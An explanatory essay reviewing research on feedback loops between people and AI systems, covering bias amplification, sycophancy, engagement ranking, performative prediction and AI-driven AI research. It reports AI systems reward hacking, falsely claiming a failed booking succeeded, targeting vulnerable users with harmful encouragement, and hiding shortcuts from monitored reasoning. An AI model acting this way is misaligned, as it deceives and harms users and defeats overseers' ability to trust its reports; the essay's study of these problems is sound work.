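AI systems and people learn from each other, so an error can pass from one to the other and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced an error through most of this loop in the laboratory.

### How an AI system magnified a small bias

Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but the participants judged 53 per cent of all the sets to be sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

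Another fifty people then did the task with the network as a partner. They gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They called 51 per cent of the sets sad in the first round and 61 per cent in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's, so the participants had learned the bias and were not just copying it.

The network magnified the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad, which was the best guess because the labels had no other pattern.

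Human partners did not have this effect. People who learned from the first group's answers called 55 per cent of the sets sad, and participants who then worked with these people picked up no measurable bias. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. Part of this difference came from the AI label. When Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32 per cent of disagreements and became more biased themselves.

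The first group's bias of 3 points grew to about 6 points in the group that worked with the AI, averaged over the session. That is a loop gain of about 2, enough for runaway growth. But nobody retrained the network on the newly biased answers to see whether the bias would grow again. The participants also had no other source of correction. Even so, the first group's bias had shrunk from 7 points to 2 with practice alone, which suggests that a balancing loop was also at work.

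Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a similar effect. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants who had to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

### Evidence counted more than once

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a loop, when many people share it, can lead to lock-in, a state in which a belief is so dominant that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of users and one AI all try to estimate the same number. Each round, every user takes a noisy measurement and consults the AI, which bases its estimate on the users' estimates.

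Users and the AI count the same evidence repeatedly, because each treats the other's views as independent evidence even though those views contain their own earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues call the AI's trust in each user λ₁ and each user's trust in the AI λ₂. A trust of 0.1 means giving the other's evidence a tenth of its stated weight. The loop gain is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where *N* − 1 is the number of users, since *N* also counts the AI.

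Suppose an AI has 100 users and trust is 0.1 in each direction. One user makes a measurement worth one unit of evidence. The AI counts it as 0.1 units, and each user then counts a tenth of that, or 0.01. Across all 100 users this adds up to one unit, as much as the original measurement, so the loop gain is exactly 1. The group becomes far more confident than its evidence justifies, but Qiu and colleagues prove that its estimate still converges on the truth.

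If trust rises to 0.11 in each direction, the gain is 1.21, and the estimate almost certainly settles on a wrong value. Older measurements have been through the loop more often than newer ones, so they carry more weight. Those from the first ten trips keep about 85 per cent of the total weight, however many others follow. If they were a little too high, the group's estimate stays too high while its confidence keeps growing. With trust of 0.09, the gain is 0.81, and the group eventually counts each measurement about five times. Because it counts them all about equally, the errors still average out.

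Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the formula that lock-in is inevitable for a chatbot with a billion users, because people give each voice less weight in a larger group. If an AI gave its whole user base the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the number of users would cancel out of the formula. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

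The model also assumes that users never discover the double counting. Near the threshold, even a slight suspicion would prevent lock-in. In the case where trust in the AI is 0.11, users would only have to lower it to 0.09 to bring the gain down to 0.99. With a gain of 10, they would have to cut their trust by nine tenths. People may not realise that they should trust the AI less. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

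### Lock-in in simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people whose opinions came from an online debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

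However, language models may converge even without a feedback loop. In the simulations of *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which used a different set-up, the opinions of model-driven agents lost 44 per cent of their variance when each agent worked alone and between 70 and 86 per cent when they worked in groups. Interaction clearly made a difference, but a simulation without solitary agents would have overstated its effect. Simulated people may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), earlier experiments in which participants revised stories found that AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI did better.

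Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop existed, this variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever OpenAI updated the models with new human data.

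On these subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend in variety turned downward at all three updates with data, although on one alternative measure it turned slightly upward at one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

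Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They did not observe what went into the models' training, so they could not trace whether beliefs passed from users into a model and back to users. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. People who learn what a chatbot is good for may ask about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs.

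### One user and an agreeable chatbot

A developer could weaken the collective loop by giving each user a personalised model. In the simulations of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a single model that kept learning from all its users reduced the variety of their language most, and personalised models reduced it least. But Qiu and colleagues point out that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

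Chatbots can reinforce a user's beliefs through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns more convinced. In early 2025, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who had first used a chatbot for office tasks, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 such cases by late 2025. It also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

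Chandra and colleagues built a model to test whether careful reasoning would protect people. In the model, a perfectly logical user starts undecided between a true and a false belief. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. To become 99 per cent sure of the false belief, the user must see 12 more facts that favour it than facts that favour the true one. The chance of this happening with an impartial chatbot is below 1 per cent.

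A sycophantic chatbot chooses the fact that best supports what the user has just said. Even if it never lies, it can find a true fact that supports the false belief 64 per cent of the time, because only one of the two available facts has to support it. A user who voices the false belief will therefore probably believe it more strongly after the round, and so be more likely to voice it again. If the chatbot may also invent facts and always flatters, half of all users end up convinced of the false belief.

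In this model, users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic are much safer, though not completely safe. They notice constant flattery and stop listening, but flattery up to half of the time is harder to detect and still misleads some of them. Knowing about the double counting would therefore weaken the loop without always breaking it. These results come from simulations of ideal reasoners, so they show that a spiral is possible, not how often real people fall into one.

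### What controlled experiments have found

Experiments with people have confirmed several parts of this loop. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In an experiment in the study's 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and they were less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. If developers train models on such reactions, later models may flatter more.

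These effects came from a single conversation, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take their problems to it instead of to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 55 per cent preferred the sycophantic one.

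Participants came to rely more on the AI, but their certainty in their own views stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like settling at a new level than runaway growth. Participants spent as much time with other people as before.

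Heavy users may be different, but they are hard to study fairly because people choose how much to use a chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot people received made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because using the chatbot made them lonelier, or because lonelier people used it more.

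*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the belief spiral. In the study, 1,500 people faced a range of decisions, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who had tried to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

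Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. When they made the chatbot much more sycophantic, opinions converged less but still did not move apart. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery. The lock-in model leaves out this kind of learning. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

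Convergence is less reassuring for a whole society than for one user. It means the chatbot did not drive people to extremes, but a chatbot that pulls everyone towards the same answer also reduces the variety of views, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. Some of the convergence was towards the truth, because the advice made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with correct answers, but that does not justify convergence on tasks that depended on personal values.

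Average results also cannot rule out rare delusions. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable, a trial the size of Ibrahim and colleagues' would include about one such person, while a chatbot with a billion users would reach a million of them.

### Losing the ability to check

People can discount an AI's errors only if they can spot them, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong and that a user catches four out of five errors. The user notices errors in 4 per cent of answers and misses them in 1 per cent. If the user gets out of practice and catches only two out of five, they notice errors in 2 per cent of answers and miss them in 3 per cent. The chatbot now seems to make half as many errors, although the user is missing three times as many. This gives the user a reason to rely on it more, which may further weaken their ability to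 spot errors.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine loss of skill with model collapse. In their model, people who rely on AI think less for themselves and write poorer text, which later AI models learn from. Wu and colleagues argue that human skill and data quality both decline beyond a critical level of reliance, but their equations do not support this. The equations treat reliance as a fixed number, so falling skill does not feed back into greater reliance. At any fixed level of reliance above zero, the system settles, and greater reliance leads to lower skill without a tipping point.

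Wu and colleagues cite research from 2011 and 2025 on how search engines and AI tools reduce mental engagement and memory. This supports the claim that reliance weakens skill, but not the claim that weaker skill increases reliance. Using AI can also improve people's judgement. When Glickman and Sharot's participants estimated what share of dots were moving right, working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's. Whether reliance weakens a skill may depend on whether people still attempt the task themselves.

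### Errors that spread from person to person

In the lock-in model, users talk only to the AI. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, let them talk to one another too. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from other people. Errors that pass between people are multiplied by α, which is above 1 if false stories are shared more than true ones. Checking and forgetting then remove a share δ of all errors. The AI is retrained on what society believes, so its own error gradually moves towards society's average. In these equations, errors die out if

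(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1.

Suppose that sharing multiplies errors by 1.2, that people get 30 per cent of their information from AI, and that checking removes 10 per cent of errors. The left-hand side is then 1.03, so errors grow. If checking removes 15 per cent, it is 0.97 and errors die out. With checking still at 10 per cent, filtering a tenth of the error out of the AI's output would be just enough to stop the growth. Unlike in the lock-in model, the number of users makes no difference, because each person divides limited attention among their sources.

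In these equations, the AI only repeats society's average error, so adding it cannot make errors grow if they would die out without it. But the network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one. If sharing neither multiplied nor reduced errors (α = 1), and the other numbers stayed as in the first example, the left-hand side would be 0.9. An AI that magnified society's errors fivefold would raise it to almost 2. Whether AI destabilises public knowledge may therefore depend less on how many people use it than on whether it magnifies the errors it learns.

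Bos and Bosi assume in their model that people's learning habits don't change. They contrast this with another 2026 model, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which AI leads people to put less effort into learning, which weakens society's knowledge. Filtering out false statements would not repair that damage, because it comes from knowledge that people never acquire.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

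All these models assume that what a chatbot says changes people's minds in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

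Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale, covert persuasion had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of that of the open conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

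One obstacle was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the people it did reach changed their views only slightly more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The effect showed no sign of building up in weekly surveys. Passing remarks may be too weak to persuade, since the covert conversations contained a median of 54 words naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones.

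The experiment also revealed a balancing loop. People with the covert version were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people per conversation but lose more users. This offers some protection against a company that wants to steer opinion unnoticed. However, Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election, and that specially trained models might persuade better than one working from instructions alone.

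The result is less reassuring about sycophancy, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against its users and had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. In the cases of delusion, users raised the idea themselves and kept returning to it, and the chatbot agreed with them.

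## When optimising a measure changes the thing measured

If a developer trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval, the chatbot may learn to flatter them. Approval is a measurable proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer was useful. Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) traces the law to monetary policy and gives the example of hospitals that pursue patient satisfaction at the expense of accurate diagnosis.

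People often use Goodhart's law to describe two different problems, a fixed gap and a feedback loop. As an example of a fixed gap, suppose a video site ranks videos by minutes watched, and some videos hold people's attention without pleasing them. A weak ranking program will find few of these videos, and a strong one will find nearly all of them. The gap between watching and enjoying was there from the start, and stronger optimisation only exposes it. Once the program has found every such video, the harm stops growing.

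The gap becomes a feedback loop if watching these videos makes people want more of them. The next version of the program learns from the new viewing records, promotes the videos more strongly and shifts tastes further. The system has then changed the data that set its next target. Pagan and colleagues point out that viewing time depends on earlier recommendations even if nobody's interests change, because people can only watch what the program offers them. Crime records likewise partly reflect earlier patrols.

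### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such a loop settles. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for instance, may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new records, the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) change again. Three quantities decide whether this process is sure to settle:

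- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between the old data and the new is the least work it would take to reshape one into the other, counting how much of the data has to move and how far.
- Joint smoothness, β, limits how much the training signal can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The training signal is the slope of the loss, the error score that training tries to minimise.
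- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters, the less a given push can move them.

Suppose the parameters change by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the training signal by at most εβ, and the best parameters for the new data move by at most εβ/γ. That is how much of the original change can return after one round of retraining, so the loop gain is at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable point if

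εβ/γ < 1.

At a stable point, the model is the best fit to the data that it helps to produce, so further retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the video site predicts how many minutes a day someone will spend on angry political videos, and offers more of them when the prediction is higher. Without the site's influence the person would watch for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes. If the site scores its predictions by squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so they cancel and the loop gain is ε.

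With ε = 0.5, a first prediction of 10 leads the person to watch for 15 minutes. The retrained model predicts 15, so the person watches for 17.5 minutes, and after the next round for 18.75. Viewing levels off at 20 minutes, twice the original amount. With ε = 1.1, the same first prediction leads to 21 minutes, then 33, then 46. After ten rounds the person watches for just over three hours a day, and the growth continues until something outside the formula, such as the need for sleep, stops it.

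A real loop may not run away even when εβ/γ is above 1, because the three quantities describe the worst case. But Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. In some of those cases, the loop swings back and forth instead of growing. For example, a traffic app might predict a jam on a bridge, so drivers avoid it. The app then predicts a clear road, and the drivers come back and cause a jam.

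*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to settle unless all three conditions hold. The neural networks behind chatbots and recommender systems generally do not satisfy strong convexity, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will settle. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people who have used a system for years may respond differently from newcomers.

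### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Within a single round of training, optimising a measure harder can expose a fixed gap between the measure and what it stands for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, in this case by how likely they are to earn a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much this score counted alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

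| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1 per cent of messages originally received a heart, so the 28 per cent increase meant 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Messages containing "bye" increased by about 2,100 per 100,000. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

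The test covered only one round, and the reward model had learned from conversations with earlier chatbots, so the test shows a gap but not a feedback loop. In a second round, users' reactions would have taught the next version to say more goodbyes if they liked them, or fewer if they found them annoying.

### Reward hacking during use

A system can also hack its reward after training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that a language model can adapt to feedback during a task without any change to its parameters, because the feedback becomes part of the text it works from. In a 2024 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a language model repeatedly revised social media posts to make them more engaging, and the posts also became more toxic.

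Each round's feedback shaped the next round's post, so the feedback loop ran within a single task, without retraining or rivals competing for the same audience. Such a loop can repeat many times in the months a developer takes to train a new model. The target did not include toxicity, so nothing in the loop counteracted it.

### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users reward harmful answers. Testing this on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so the researchers used other language models to simulate the users. Over several rounds, they retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

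Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users gave it poor ratings when it reported the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

The most worrying result came from a setting that resembled therapy. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but as few as 2 per cent rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful desires, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them. The researchers had described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which must have made them easier to spot, but the chatbot also targeted such users without that description.

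Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them, and even a perfectly representative sample would include 98 users who received good advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that had learned to target the vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

The remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. In the booking setting, having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies, but the chatbot steered more users away from booking instead. Google described a similar problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). When a training run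 accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Williams and colleagues' simulated users mostly kept the same tastes throughout, so repeated training exploited a fixed gap. The team trained each model until its ratings stopped rising, so the process settled, though at a harmful point. One setting came closer to a true loop because the chatbot changed the people whose feedback trained it. It persuaded hesitant users to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who enjoyed it gave its later messages better ratings. The researchers themselves call this set-up unrealistic.

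These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but the incentive does not depend on one model. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy, which is some reassurance about newer ones. But an average over all users would miss manipulation that targets only some of them.

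### Fifteen versions of one chatbot

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full record of a loop in a real product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, their team at Meta built fifteen versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, people's conversations with each version helped to train the next. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users did with them.

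The preference data changed between versions of the chatbot. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted which answer human raters preferred in 72.5 per cent of cases in September's data, but in only 57.2 per cent in October's, where guessing would have scored 50. Retraining on the October data restored the score to 72.1. A feedback loop would produce such a drop, but the product and its features were also changing, so it is impossible to tell from the drop how much the chatbot itself had shifted the data.

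A chatbot's habit can grow during training even when it earns no reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not affect the reward. The chatbot's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. When an earlier version of the same chatbot wrote those messages, a habit can pass from one version to the next.

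The reward model rated version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from the public, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal conversations. Active users engaged 2.9 per cent less with the characters, and the chatbot used far more emojis. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard against an unreliable score. It set a ceiling of 65 per cent for later versions and changed the training data, and engagement began to rise again.

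This was a balancing loop, and it worked because Meta tested each version against the engagement it wanted as well as the reward model's prediction. But engagement is itself a proxy. The team judged its models on engagement, safety and how well they stayed in character, so a version that people used more but that left them worse off could still have counted as a success.

Nie and colleagues also decided against training the chatbot directly on predicted user reactions. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on these reactions learns to flatter. The team now uses such predictions only to help select training examples. This is more cautious than the approach Han and colleagues took at the same company, although user reactions still somewhat influence the next version.

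### What engagement ranking does to people

Social media feeds ranked posts by expected engagement well before chatbots became popular. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that the platform's algorithm ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's posts, and they did not prefer the political posts it picked. This is good evidence that what engages people differs from what they say they want, but the study measured only immediate reactions.

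Longer experiments have often found no political effect. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds in several ways, such as showing posts in chronological order or showing fewer from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarisation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative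 activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the algorithmic feed was the default and people on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the opposing party. The new accounts people followed could influence their later feeds, completing a loop, but the experiment did not test whether this made the shift in opinion grow.

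Stray and colleagues tested whether ranking social media feeds differently could reduce polarisation. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 consenting participants either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, while another added news from reliable sources.

On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-term increase in the United States. The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people rated their experience of social media slightly worse. The study had ten main outcomes,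 and if these were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant about 40 per cent of the time. The polarisation result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction, of 2.1 points, in an earlier experiment on X.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only some users, so people writing posts still had reason to write what the ordinary algorithm rewarded. If a whole platform rewarded calmer posts, writers would have a reason to produce more of them, which is why Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect from a platform-wide change. By the same logic, an algorithm that rewards anger may do more harm than these experiments can detect, because it encourages people to write angrier posts. The experiments measure the feed's effect on readers, which seems weak, but not this feedback loop through writers.

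*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how rankings change as people respond to them. The model predicts that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings will together increase polarisation and the consumption of extreme content, and a controlled experiment supported this prediction. This makes the feedback loop more plausible, though an experiment may leave out balancing loops that operate on a live platform.

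### Would a better measure solve the problem?

A sceptic could reply that these are ordinary specification errors, which designers could fix by choosing a better measure, without any theory of loops. Much of the evidence fits this view. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes when they gave hearts a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and Meta recovered from version 12 by relying less on its reward model. Better measures need not hurt business either. Stray and colleagues' alternatives reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes a day.

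A better measure can still have side effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with. In a feedback loop, the measure also goes out of date, as Meta's reward model did within a month, so designers have to keep updating it.

Even a perfect measure of accuracy can reward a system for changing people. Suppose that, without any influence, one group would click on political videos 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and that predictions influence clicks with a loop gain of 0.25. By Perdomo and colleagues' formulas, ordinary retraining settles when the groups click 77 and 23 per cent of the time. A designer might try to correct for the loop by choosing the model with the lowest error after counting its own influence. That model pushes the groups further apart,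 to 80 and 20 per cent, because people who behave more consistently are easier to predict.

A loop can settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the worst possible model, as measured by the error that retraining was meant to reduce. In that example, this happens whenever the loop gain is between 0.5 and 1, a range in which Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees that retraining will settle.

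The sceptic is therefore right about fixed gaps, which account for most of the chatbot evidence so far. But when a system changes the people it learns from, its designers also have to decide how much change is acceptable. They cannot rely on users' later reactions to settle this, because the system has helped shape those reactions.

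## AI that speeds up AI research

A system can also push its optimisation further by changing itself, or at least its successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement. Developers use AI to build better AI, then use that AI to build the next. This loop begins as soon as AI does a useful share of the research, even if it doesn't yet outdo people at all intellectual work.

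Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Computing power matters most in the second step, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

### The return on research

Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The return on research, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

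Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. For example, if *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the work and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times the work and takes 1.35 times as long.

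If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold improvement) would take these times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

The return *r* acts as a loop gain for percentage changes. Software that is 1 per cent better supplies 1 per cent more labour, and 1 per cent more cumulative effort makes software *r* per cent better. If *r* is below 1, progress slows but does not stop, because the AI researchers keep working. If *r* is above 1, efficiency in the formula becomes infinite within a finite time (about four and a half years at *r* = 1.2), so in practice some limit would have to end the acceleration.

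*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates the loop with *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, the values in the first and last rows of the table, and a central value of about 1.2. If equal percentage steps within that range are equally likely, the chance that *r* is above 1 is 58 per cent. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated *r* at about 1.4 for image-recognition software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from such evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. However, the evidence comes from human researchers whose computing power was also growing, so it is hard to say how much labour alone achieved.

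### What the evidence of 2026 measures

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that a model should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

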